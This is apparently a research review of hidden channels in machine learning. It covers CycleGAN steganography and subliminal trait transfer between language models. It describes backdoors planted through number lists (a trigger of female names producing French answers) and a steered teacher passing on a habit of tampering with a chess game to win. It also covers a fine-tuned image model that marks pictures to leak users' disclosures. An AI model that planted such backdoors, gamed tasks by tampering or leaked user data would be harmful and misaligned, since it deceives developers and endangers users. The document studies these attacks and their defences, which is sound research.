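*Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar method to translate between photographs of shoes and drawings of their edges. An extra network, the encoder, stores what a drawing leaves out, such as the shoe's colour, in a separate set of numbers called a latent code. The photograph generator receives both the drawing and the code.

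The researchers compared this with a CycleGAN that also gave its generators random numbers but had no encoder to put information into those numbers. When the comparison model received a real drawing, different random numbers produced different shoes. When it received a drawing that it had made from a photograph, it produced the same shoe every time, because it had hidden the shoe's appearance in the drawing. An extra input does not stop a model from hiding information unless training makes the model use that input. With the encoder, adding noise to the drawings degraded the reconstructions less.

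*Asymmetric GAN for Unpaired Image-to-image Translation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019) adds a code only on the side that needs extra information. The researchers describe it as "another container" for details that the generators would otherwise hide. When turning street photographs into label maps, their model labelled 74.9% of pixels correctly, compared with 58.4% for CycleGAN. They also report that the model was less sensitive to small disturbances.

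Whoever controls an open channel can use it to steer the output. To evaluate their model, Almahairi and colleagues searched for the code that would make it produce a particular shoe from a given drawing. The search works like the 2017 attack, except that it adjusts the code instead of the drawing's pixels. Over 200 test pairs, the average error was 0.070, compared with 0.184 for an ordinary CycleGAN, which has no code to adjust.

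This helps a defender, who knows where the information is. An operator who doesn't need an exact reconstruction can discard a code from an untrusted source and use a random one. A fourth image channel would need to be replaced in the same way, since someone looking at the map's colours would not see its contents.

### Using the hidden information to prevent false details

StegoGAN, by Wu and colleagues, identifies content that exists in only one kind of image, such as the place names on maps, by using the information a translator would normally hide. A translator trained on maps with place names tends to add false ones, because its discriminator is more likely to classify a map without names as fake.

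During training, G starts from a real map and computes a set of internal features, z. A small additional network, M, gives each feature a score from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that it has no counterpart in photographs. The scores split the features into two parts:

z_unmatched = M(z) ⊙ z, and z_matched = (1 − M(z)) ⊙ z

where ⊙ multiplies the features and scores one by one. G draws the photograph from z_matched alone. StegoGAN then adds faint noise to the photograph to destroy anything hidden in its pixels, and passes z_unmatched directly to F, which needs it to restore the names.

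When F translates a real photograph during training, it also receives unmatched features from a real map. It can use those features to satisfy the discriminator without inventing names. After training, F receives only the photograph and draws a map without names.

A penalty keeps most of M's scores near zero. Without it, the network can send everything through the open path and never learn to translate. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalty, FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, rose from 77 to 271.

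The researchers tested StegoGAN on tasks where the correct output never contained the unmatched feature, so any instance of it was an error added by the model. On French maps, 66.1% of pixels closely matched the correct colour, compared with 15.1% for CycleGAN and 54.5% for the best competing model. On Google maps, StegoGAN added no highways, even when 65% of the training maps contained them. On brain scans, a tumour detector wrongly flagged 1.1 pixels in 10,000 in StegoGAN's output, compared with 21.9 in CycleGAN's. These large gains in reliability were measured on ordinary images, not on images that an attacker had altered.

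### Whether the remedies stop an attacker

Bashkirova, Utz, Almahairi, Wu and their colleagues evaluated their models with random noise, palette rounding or measures of translation quality. None repeated the 2017 search for an ordinary-looking map that makes G produce a chosen photograph. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the CycleGAN case and still bases its account of the vulnerability on the original demonstration.

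Resistance to random noise is a poor substitute for that test. Suppose G strongly amplifies 1% of the possible directions of change in a map, all equally, and does not respond to the rest. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so only about 1% of its squared size falls in the ones G amplifies. An attacker can put the whole change in those directions and move the output ten times as far with a change of the same size. In a colour map 256 pixels square, the attacker has nearly 2,000 such directions to combine.

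Noise training should make the attack somewhat harder because it penalises high gain. But it penalises only the average effect of noise, so G can stay very sensitive in a few directions if they help enough with reconstruction. Utz and colleagues filtered images only when computing the cycle loss, so an attacker's map would reach G unfiltered unless the operator also ran the filter in normal use. Even then, an attacker who knew about the filter could look for changes that pass through it.

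The usual defence against chosen perturbations is to train on them. Bashkirova and colleagues did not do this because they could not isolate F's hidden signal from the rest of the image, and training another network to generate attacks at every step would have taken too much time and memory. However, the replication by Crawford and colleagues found that, for classifiers, training directly on adversarial examples gave far more protection than the indirect method.

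A proper test would run the targeted search against each repaired G, using many maps and target photographs and the same limit on visible changes. The attacker should know which remedy the developer used and be able to compute gradients through any filter. Aerial photographs would be the best starting point, since the original attack worked there and the remedies barely reduced noise sensitivity.

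## Traits and backdoors passed through training data

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This is a cheap way to give a smaller model some of a larger model's abilities. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can also acquire traits of the teacher that the text never mentions.

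In their best-known experiment, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model instructed to love owls. It wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers threw out any output that referred to owls. They then trained another copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls much more often than it had before the training. The preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a student built on Qwen, a different family of models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that traits have also passed through code and written-out reasoning.

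### Why a student drifts towards its teacher

As a toy example, suppose a model has a single adjustable weight w, which starts at 1. Its score for owls is 2w and its score for a certain number is 3w. Training the teacher to like owls raises w to 1.1, which raises the owl score from 2 to 2.2 and the number score from 3 to 3.3. A student that also starts at 1 and is trained to match the teacher's number score has to raise w to 1.1 too. Its owl score then rises to 2.2, although nobody trained it on owls. A student built on a different base model might have an owl score of −2w, and the same training would then lower that score from −2 to −2.2.

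Real models have billions of weights, so a student could match the numbers by changing different weights from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved, however, that a small step of imitation cannot take the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a short derivation. Both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's training adds a small change Δ_T. Let J describe how strongly each output responds to each weight for a given input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student minimises half the average squared difference, its first gradient step, with step size η, is

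Δ_S ≈ η E[JᵀJ] Δ_T

where E is an average over the training inputs. The overlap between the two changes is therefore

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η E‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student moves either partly along the teacher's change or at right angles to it. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change was one small gradient step on a loss that falls as the model's preference for owls grows, then to first order the student's step cannot raise that loss.

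The proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If they started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would mostly reflect differences between the two base models, and J would differ too. The proof also doesn't show how far the student moves, and it covers only one small step, while normal training takes thousands.

Cloud and colleagues also built a small test case. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and has extra outputs that are not used in this training. A student with the same initial weights learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise, and can then recognise digits well above chance. Madl reused this test case and calculated the cosine of the angle between the student's first training step and the teacher's change in weights. The cosine predicted how much ability would transfer, with a rank correlation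 of about 0.95.

### A backdoor and a habit of cheating

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether training data could pass on behaviour more complex than a preference for owls, which a one-line instruction can produce. To test a backdoor, they trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt introduced someone with a female name, and in English otherwise. The teacher answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others.

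The teacher then continued lists of numbers, which contained no names and no French. The researchers scored each answer by how much more likely the teacher was to give it than the original model was, and kept the top half. This left about 90,000 lists, which they used to train a student from the same base model. They ran the procedure three times, with a new teacher each time.

On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. The rate for female names varied widely between students, at 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. The average rate was 20.2% for female names that had not appeared in the teacher's training and 17.3% for an unfamiliar prompt template, so the students had learned a weak version of the general rule and not just memorised particular names.

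Besides the lists themselves, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position, restricted to tokens that occur in number lists. These probabilities show how likely the alternatives were, whereas a list records only the token the teacher picked.

Dubiński and colleagues trained another student on written lists alone, using a teacher with a steering vector instead of a trained backdoor. This took 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many as before, and the student first answered in French after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French answers on female names reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

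The chess experiment used *ctfish*, a test that pits a model against a chess engine it cannot beat fairly. The model can win only by tampering with the game, for example by changing the stored positions of the pieces. A steering vector made the teacher try this in nearly every game. Three students then trained on the teacher's probabilities for 100,000 lists of numbers. They tried to tamper in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while the base model tried in 10.9%.

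Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers with random steering vectors, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not by itself make a model cheat. Each student played only 64 games, and another AI model judged which actions counted as attempts. The wins are stronger evidence of cheating, because a student could not have won fairly.

Skills transferred too, though less reliably. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's written answers to everyday instructions, leaving out anything about counting or spelling. The training data did not include the teacher's probabilities. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the base model's answers. Accuracy reached 59.8% when the researchers trained only the attention layers, the parts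 of the network that combine information from different tokens.

They also trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, outputs that no model could have seen before. The predictions of a student trained on unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This was the best result from three random networks, and on the other two the student did slightly worse than a linear formula. A student without access to the teacher's probabilities learned the answer format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

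### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

Blank and colleagues argue that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, shifting the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction. The shift changes what the teacher says about animals and, as a side effect, which numbers it picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers develops a similar shift and so acquires the teacher's preference for the animal.

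To test this, they measured the teacher's average shift and removed it while the teacher wrote its lists, leaving the instruction in place. Students trained on these lists acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead took students trained on ordinary lists and undid the shift that training had produced, those students lost more than half of the preference. The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, those that a steering vector could make the base model favour were mostly the ones students came to prefer, with a correlation of 0.75.

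It also helps explain why a different base model usually blocks the transfer. Blank and colleagues steered OLMo, another open model, towards a trait using its own vector. This made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait, a result similar to the owl score of −2w in the toy example.

Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a single vector can explain everything that transfers. They trained steering vectors directly on the letter-counting and random-network tasks and compared them with their best student models.

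| Test | Student | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, ordinary inputs (variation explained) | 38% | 39% |
| Random network, inputs halfway between those in training | 29% | 11% |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 (accuracy) | 59.8% | 48.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15, absent from the teacher's training | 11.1% | 0.0% |

The students generalised better, which suggests they had learned something more than a constant shift. But the researchers added each vector at only one layer and one position in the text. A vector added more widely might have done better, since the chess teacher was only a steered model and its habit transferred well.

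Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain the effect through the training data instead of the model's activations. They start from an approximation:

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

The log-probability that a model gives response r to prompt p under a standing instruction s is about φ(s) · ψ(p, r), where the functions φ and ψ turn text into vectors of roughly 10,000 numbers. An instruction to love owls changes this log-probability by about v · ψ(p, r), where v is φ(s) minus its value with no instruction. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain that a teacher with the instruction tends to write responses for which this change is positive, even when the responses are only numbers. By their account, training on each response pushes the student slightly along v, and the pushes add up.

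For example, if each list pushes the student 0.01 units towards owls and 1 unit in a random direction, the push towards owls totals 1 after 100 lists, against a random drift of about 10. After a million lists, it totals 10,000, against a drift of about 1,000.

Experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). The paper's explanation is that the student has to infer a vector from its noisy, distorted effects. In the derivation above, the matrix E[JᵀJ] causes the distortion because it weakens some parts of the teacher's change more than others. Correcting for this kind of distortion substantially improved the direction that the student learned in a single step.

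If log-linear accumulation is right, an attacker could pass on a trait by selecting from existing data, without having a teacher model write any. Aden-Ali and colleagues started with an existing collection of response pairs, each with one response marked as better. They selected the pairs in which an instruction such as "answer in Spanish" most increased a model's preference for the response marked as better. The collection contained no Spanish, yet a student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. The method also passed on a fondness for an animal and the persona of an evil ruler, and it worked across model families.

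Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed a narrower explanation called token entanglement. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing one internal vector with a separate output vector for each token. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so the output vectors overlap. Making "owl" more likely therefore makes certain numbers slightly more likely too, and a student that learns to output those numbers more often also becomes more likely to output "owl". If so, numbers in a prompt could also shift a model's answers without any training.

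Entanglement can't fully explain the transfer, because Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still transferred after they removed the entangled tokens from the training data. They traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the points in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Blank and colleagues add that a student with a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which would be odd if training had only made the word "cat" more likely.

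Madl did find strong evidence of entanglement in one setting. Student models learned from a teacher's probabilities, but the training ignored one target word, the name of a commercial entity. Their probability of saying the word still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level. When Madl edited the word's output vector so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours, the effect nearly vanished, while random edits of the same size made no difference. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users' false claims, instead depended mainly on the rest of the network. Madl concludes that the route depends on the trait and the training method, which fits the mixed evidence better than any single explanation.

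### The dispute over LoRA and what Subliminal Steering adds

Most of these experiments train the student with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank sets the size of these matrices. Nief and colleagues (2026) called subliminal learning a LoRA artefact because in their experiments it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models. They found that transfer required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweighed the signal.

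Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, showed that neither condition is essential. They replaced the teacher's instruction with a steering vector trained to make the teacher say a chosen word or phrase, then had it write lists of numbers as before. They tested four models with nine animals and eight longer phrases, such as the false claim that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple. Instructing the teacher passed on animal preferences clearly in only one of the four models, while steering it did so in all four. The steered preferences also transferred when they trained all the student's weights, and when they used plain gradient descent after a careful search for settings.

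That undermines the claim that the effect is only an artefact of LoRA. Feng (2026) also reported transfer at every rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data. But training settings matter a great deal. When Dubiński and colleagues applied LoRA of the same rank to all layers instead of only the attention layers in their backdoor experiment, French answers fell from 23.5% to at most 1.0%.

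*Subliminal Steering* also shows that an attacker can have more choice over what to transmit. Training on the lists consistently made a student more likely to produce the chosen phrase, but the probability stayed low, so students would rarely produce it unprompted. Morgulis and Hewitt suspect that the student's existing tendencies and safety training keep the probability low.

The lists still contained detailed information about the vector. Morgulis and Hewitt froze a fresh copy of the model and trained a single new vector to reproduce the steered lists. For Qwen, the new vector's cosine similarity to the original ranged from 0.16 to 0.97, depending on the phrase. When they added vectors recovered this way to the model, it sometimes repeated the hidden phrase word for word.

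### What an attacker would need

To pass on a trait through number lists, an attacker must control the teacher model, and the victim must train a student from the same base model on the teacher's output. The attacker does not need access to the student. The attacker could publish a model that looks useful for generating training data, or sell the data directly. A shared base model is plausible because many developers start from the same few open-weight models.

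Access to the teacher's probabilities greatly affects how much data the attack needs. A victim who runs the attacker's open-weight model can train on those probabilities directly, as in the main backdoor experiment and the chess experiment. Someone who buys finished text gets only the tokens the teacher chose, and transferring the backdoor that way took millions of lists of numbers. That much numerical data would be expensive and conspicuous, though simpler traits need far less.

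Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, report a much lower threshold. They first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to correct users' mistakes. After they trained it further on about 250 number lists from a sycophantic teacher, its sycophancy rate jumped to about 94%. Students trained on more of these lists also did worse on truthfulness and reasoning, among other measures, than students trained on lists from the original model. The threshold is doubtful because the replies were scored by a small sentence-similarity model, which measures how closely two texts resemble each other and can easily miss whether a reply accepts or rejects a false claim.

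Even with the right access, the results are hard to control. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to pass on preferences for 12 animals through number lists. In a small Qwen model, a teacher that favoured eagles raised the average probability of naming an eagle by 51 percentage points, but one that favoured elephants lowered the probability of naming an elephant by 22 points. An attacker could test traits in advance on a copy of the base model, but would have to guess the victim's training settings. Real training sets would probably also mix the attacker's data with other material, which the main experiments on backdoors and chess did not test.

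An attacker who selects from existing data has to influence which examples the victim trains on, but doesn't have to supply a teacher or match the student's base model.

### Filtering, rewording and changing the base model

Removing examples that mention the trait offers little protection, since the researchers had already done this in the experiments above. Dubiński and colleagues kept only numbers and separators in the chess data, and the students still cheated. Madl's training ignored the target word, but the word still became far more likely. In the sycophancy experiment, Madl hid the words that signal agreement or correction, and students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect.

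Rewording has not proved reliable either. Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the prompts in a set of maths problems but left the teacher's answers unchanged, and many students still acquired the teacher's favourite animal. This is a weak test of rewording, because the teacher's signal is in its answers. They also cite a 2026 study by Gisler, He and Qiu, in which traits passed through faithful paraphrases and even through text whose meaning contradicted the traits. A developer could have a clean model rewrite the answers, but there is no obvious way to paraphrase a list of numbers.

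Using a different base model works much better as a defense when a teacher has written the training data. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from another family, on answers from their letter-counting teacher, it scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%) and the untrained model (9.8%). Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

The protection is limited, because the pairs that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected worked across model families, and *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports passing on positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin through normal-looking text. A teacher can express an attitude in ordinary prose in ways that different models can pick up, while the signal in a list of numbers seems to depend much more on the particular model.

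### Changing how the student learns

Yanagisawa and colleagues proposed "liminal training", which discourages the student from moving away from its base model early on. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_task + λ(t) · KL(base ‖ student)

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ on the training answers. The weight λ stays constant for the first pass through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The table shows average changes across five models, in percentage points. The animal columns give the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal, averaged over training.

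| Training | Animal preference, number lists | Animal preference, maths reasoning | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from a neutral teacher | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Data from a biased teacher | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Data from a biased teacher, with the penalty | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

Liminal training removed most of the unwanted preference with little loss of maths accuracy on average. It did better than stopping training early or freezing some of the layers. But it did poorly on some models. In Google's Gemma model, a preference for wolves rose by 54 points without the penalty and still rose by 20 points with it. Llama's gain in maths was 7.3 points smaller with the penalty.

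Timing mattered in a test where the teacher wrote its maths reasoning in French. After ordinary training, the student answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time on average. Liminal training kept this rate at its starting level of 5.5%, while a penalty applied only at the end left it at 39.1%. The French was visible in the training data, so the test measured how well these methods limit an obvious habit rather than a hidden one.

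Yanagisawa and colleagues did not test backdoors, and they could not get misalignment to transfer reliably enough to study it. The penalty compares the two models only on the training data. For the French backdoor, that data would be lists of numbers, with no prompts that contain a name.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, instead use several sources of data for the same task. They train a separate teacher on each source, combine the teachers' predictions to write new answers, and train a fresh student on those answers. One of their rules for combining predictions takes the lowest probability any teacher gives each token, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one teacher gives a token 5% and another gives it 1%, averaging would give 3% and preserve half of the suspicious increase, while the minimum is 1% before rescaling.

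In one test, two sources both taught a student model to end its answers with a joke, but one also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other a hidden preference for eagles. Narang and colleagues report that the student kept the jokes while the method suppressed the preferences. The method depends on more sources teaching the useful behaviour than any one unwanted behaviour, so an attacker who supplied most of the sources under different names could defeat it.

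### Auditing the data or the finished model

An auditor who reads the examples one at a time may find nothing, because the signal can be spread across the whole dataset. In the discussion of *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a co-author reports warning Claude that a dataset might be poisoned and asking it to name the poison. Claude succeeded in one of three cases.

Methods that analyse a whole dataset look more promising. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, which searches for a prompt that reflects what the data would teach. It recovered prompts that matched the hidden trait in data chosen by the selection method of Aden-Ali and colleagues. Vector recovery, from *Subliminal Steering*, can also reveal a hidden phrase, but it assumes that the teacher was steered in a particular way. In early tests it failed on lists from a teacher whose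 preference came from an instruction.

A developer can also check the student after training. Madl's tool detects words that have become unusually likely and tests whether overlapping output vectors are responsible. If so, it can edit the vectors to remove the effect. It would not catch the sycophancy, which all four audits that Madl tried failed to detect in two model families. Comparing the student's first step with the teacher's change worked very well in the digit experiment but was not a reliable screen for language models.

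Backdoors are hard to find by testing the student's behaviour. The French students gave no French answers to prompts with male names or no name, so a test without female names would have missed the backdoor. Female names are common enough that a broad test would probably include some, but an attacker could choose a much rarer trigger.

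## Hidden signals across images and text

A signal written in one medium can affect another when the same network handles both. In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, and a language model processes them alongside the vectors for words, using the same weights. In a text-to-image system, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide a diffusion model as it generates the image. The text encoder can itself be a vision-language model, as in the image generator Qwen-Image 2.1, which uses Qwen3-VL. Unified models produce both text and images within one conversation.

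Training the language model on text alone can therefore change how it represents pictures and what an attached image generator produces. Since lists of numbers can pass a preference from one language model to another, training on the same lists might also change the generator's images.

### From lists of numbers to pictures of cats

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) instructed each teacher model, built on Qwen3-VL, to love one of 35 things, including animals, colours, patterns, art styles and everyday objects. Each teacher wrote 100,000 lists of numbers, and students from the same base model trained on them. The training data contained no images, and training left the image encoder unchanged.

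They first checked whether the students represented unrelated pictures, such as clouds, differently from the base model. For a cat student, they calculated

shift = (h̄_student − h̄_base) · d / ‖d‖²

Here h̄ is a model's average activation over 160 unrelated pictures, and d points from the average activation for photos of other animals to the average for photos of cats. A shift of 100% would mean that h̄ had moved towards cats by the full distance between those two averages. The average shift was 5.4% for animals and colours, and 53 of 56 students moved towards their teacher's favourite. Students whose teacher had no instruction hardly moved. The shift also appeared in all 18 students built on Molmo2, a different vision-language model.

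Amjith and colleagues then replaced Qwen-Image's text encoder with a student and left the diffusion model unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points more often the generator drew the student's trait when the prompt didn't specify it.

| Student's trait | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | +9.4 | 2.6 to 16.7 |
| Cat | +8.9 | 3.7 to 14.6 |
| Owl | +7.9 | 2.1 to 15.2 |
| Lion | +4.7 | 1.0 to 9.4 |
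| Tiger | +4.2 | 0.5 to 8.3 |
| Art styles | +0.8 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Colours | +0.6 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Patterns | −1.6 | −3.1 to −0.4 |

Each animal's figure comes from a single prompt, and the effect can be smaller on other prompts. Over 15 prompts, cat students raised the share of cat pictures by 5.3 points. The effect seems specific to the animal, since cat students did not produce more lions. It does not depend on LoRA, the training method at the centre of the dispute over subliminal learning in text. Cat students with fully retrained language models raised the share of cats by 21.4 points on one prompt, compared with 9.9 for LoRA students.

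The topic transferred much more reliably than the teacher's attitude to it. Students of a teacher that hated cats also made the generator draw more cats, by 7.8 points on prompts about a loved animal and 15.1 on prompts about a hated one. An attacker who controlled the teacher could make a subject appear more often, but might not be able to choose how the model treats it. Amjith and colleagues note that attitudes may transfer better when students learn from the teacher's probabilities instead of its written lists.

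### Why the animal changes but the colour does not

The proposed mechanism extends the steering-vector account of subliminal learning. Amjith and colleagues tested whether a student adds roughly the same vector to every token. They averaged the student's change in activations over ordinary text tokens, then added this average to every token in the untrained base model.

Adding the vector moved unrelated pictures 211% as far towards the trait as the student did. It overshoots partly because training changed the text tokens, where the vector was measured, more than the image tokens. Adding the vector to the text encoder raised the share of cat pictures by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the students. A constant vector is therefore enough to produce the effect, although outside the trait's direction it only loosely resembles the student's change to image tokens.

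To find out why colours behave differently, they measured how the encoder's activations change when a prompt names a colour, as in "a crimson dress" instead of "a dress". They then added this change to the plain prompt, spread evenly over all its tokens or concentrated on one. Adding it to "dress" produced crimson, but spreading it evenly produced little. Art styles similarly depended on adding the change to the word "picture". For animals, an even spread was enough, which fits what a constant vector can do.

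The student's vector is also small, moving a prompt only about 3% of the way towards naming the trait. A colour student's vector put on the noun at eight times its normal size still did not make the colour appear. If the effect grows in proportion, a vector of that size moves the prompt only about a quarter of the way towards naming the colour, which may be too little even in the right place.

### Reading the trait from the weights

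A colour student makes almost no visible difference to generated pictures, so looking at the pictures would not reveal its hidden preference. Amjith and colleagues therefore devised the "weight lens", which looks for the trait in the change that training made to the weights. It gives each candidate word w a score:

s(w) = Σₘ ‖τ_wᵀ ΔWₘ‖²

ΔWₘ is the change to one of the matrices that write into the model's activations, and τ_w is the direction that represents the word in the base model, relative to the other candidates. If training made these matrices write more strongly along the direction for "owl", that word gets a high score. The method needs no training data and does not run the student.

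Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the exact trait first for 24 of 30 animal and colour students, including 14 of the 15 colour students, and in the top ten for all 30. The misses were close, with "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for a teal one. Among just 30 animals or colours, the lens ranked the right one first for 25 students. Picking the answer whose probability had grown by the largest factor from the base model was right for only 5.

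The lens gives some word the top score even when a student has no hidden trait, so an auditor needs a baseline. Amjith and colleagues used the scores of ten neutral students as that baseline and separated students with and without a trait almost perfectly.

Dislikes were harder to identify. For 19 students whose teachers hated the trait, the basic lens returned words such as "coward" and "stressful" but never ranked the trait in its top ten. A modified version found the trait for 10 of the 19 by removing the highest-scoring word's direction and searching again. An auditor who has the original weights could use the lens to check a text encoder before installing it. But the lens has been shown to work on simple concepts with short names, and it may not find a word that identifies a backdoor linking a trigger to a complicated behaviour.

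### From counting shapes to choosing a panda

Unlike the number lists above, the training data in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) included pictures, but none showed the target animals. The researchers trained a teacher to prefer one of six animals when choosing between two photographs. A control teacher trained on the same pairs but picked the target only half the time.

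Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in simple synthetic pictures and answered with eight numbers from a range set by the count. For four shapes, for example, the numbers had to be from 25 to 49. Each picture therefore had many correct answers, and a teacher's preference could affect which one it chose. The researchers kept 8,000 pictures for which both teachers had counted correctly and followed the format. They then trained two fresh copies of the base model on the same pictures and questions, one with each teacher's numbers.

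In the test, each student chose from six photographs, one of each animal, in 1,200 different panels. The measure of transfer was the difference between the two students:

Δ = share choosing the target (biased teacher's student) − share choosing it (control teacher's student)

The largest gap came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Its control student chose the panda 30.5% of the time and the biased teacher's student 40.4%, a difference of 9.9 points (95% interval 7.8 to 12.1). In a larger Qwen model, the largest gap was 6.0 points, for dolphins. All the students could still identify the animals almost perfectly when asked by name, so the training had changed their choices without affecting their ability to recognise the animals.

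The matched control makes this a careful demonstration that the effect exists, but the panda result probably overstates its usual size. It is the largest result from 48 combinations of animal, model and method of choosing the numbers. When the panda teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of always choosing the most likely ones, the gap fell to 1.6 points. In the runs for which Hatami and colleagues give exact rates, the teachers picked their target at least 98% of the time, so students acquired only a small part of the preference.

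In the panda experiment, the gap grew from 3.2 points with 512 examples to 9.9 with 8,000, but the larger datasets also meant more training steps, and other models showed no steady increase. Preferences for features of faces, such as beards, headwear and open mouths, transferred weakly if at all. In a small Qwen model, the gaps ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points, and most of the intervals included zero.

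The training passed on more than a tendency to select one answer, because the students' explanations changed as well. Hatami and colleagues asked the panda models to explain their choices, removed the animals' names and compared the remaining words. Even when the teacher and both students had chosen the same picture, the biased teacher's student shared more of the teacher's vocabulary than the control student did, with overlap scores of 14.5 and 8.8 out of 100.

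### Writing a conversation into a later picture

A user of a unified model may discuss their health and then ask for a picture of a bicycle in the same chat. The earlier messages remain in the model's context while it draws, so traces of them could end up in the picture. In *The Poisoned Conversation*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) first looked for such traces in two unmodified models, BAGEL and OmniGen2.

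For each sensitive topic, they generated 500 pictures after a chat that mentioned it and 500 after a neutral chat, using the same picture requests. They then summarized each picture with CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart using those summaries. For BAGEL, the classifier did little better than guessing. OmniGen2 leaked more, especially about pregnancy, but in that case people could see the influence in the pictures.

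The test therefore found no reliable hidden leak of this kind from ordinary training, but it could have missed a small one because each classifier was tested on only about 100 pictures. CLIP also mainly captures what a picture shows, so it may miss faint patterns like those CycleGAN hides in its maps.

Braun and colleagues then built a channel deliberately. They trained one small network to turn a 48-bit message into a faint change in a picture's compressed representation, and another to recover the message from the finished picture. They then fine-tuned the unified model to add a chosen message whenever the earlier chat contained a particular disclosure, and otherwise to draw as before. The message indicates only that the disclosure occurred. Someone who later finds the picture online can check for the message without seeing the chat.

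The researchers tested 13 disclosures, including depression, pregnancy and being Hindu, using wordings that were not in the model's training data. At a 1% false-positive rate on pictures from neutral chats, the detector caught 70% of the marked pictures on average. For depression in OmniGen2, it caught all of them, even with three unrelated exchanges between the disclosure and the picture request. One model could also carry a different mark for each of three disclosures.

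Even this accuracy would leave an attacker unsure about individuals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures follow a mention of depression. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 199 pictures, about half of them by mistake. Several pictures from the same person might reduce the uncertainty, if the detector did not make the same error on each one.

The mark survives editing much better than CycleGAN's hidden signal, which JPEG compression destroyed. Across seven kinds of editing, including resizing, blurring and compression, detection averaged 95.3% for OmniGen2 and 96.7% for BAGEL at a 5% false alarm rate, almost the same as without editing. The mark is probably more robust because the picture carries only one known message, which the attacker can repeat many times, while CycleGAN had to store the details of a whole photograph.

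Defenders had little success without the attacker's decoder. Classifiers based on general signs of image tampering scored between 0.46 and 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scanners for malicious prompts flagged none of the chats, as expected, because a statement like "I am pregnant" contains no malicious instruction. Braun and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive conversations separate from image requests. That would keep the disclosure out of the model's context, but users would have to remember to do it.

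This attack leaks information about the user to the attacker, who does not choose what the picture shows. The fine-tuning is designed to discourage visible changes to the picture.

### A backdoor that runs from text to image to text

The same group used a unified model to choose visible content in *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026). They studied unified autoregressive models, which represent a picture as a sequence of tokens and generate them one at a time, as a language model generates words:

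p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

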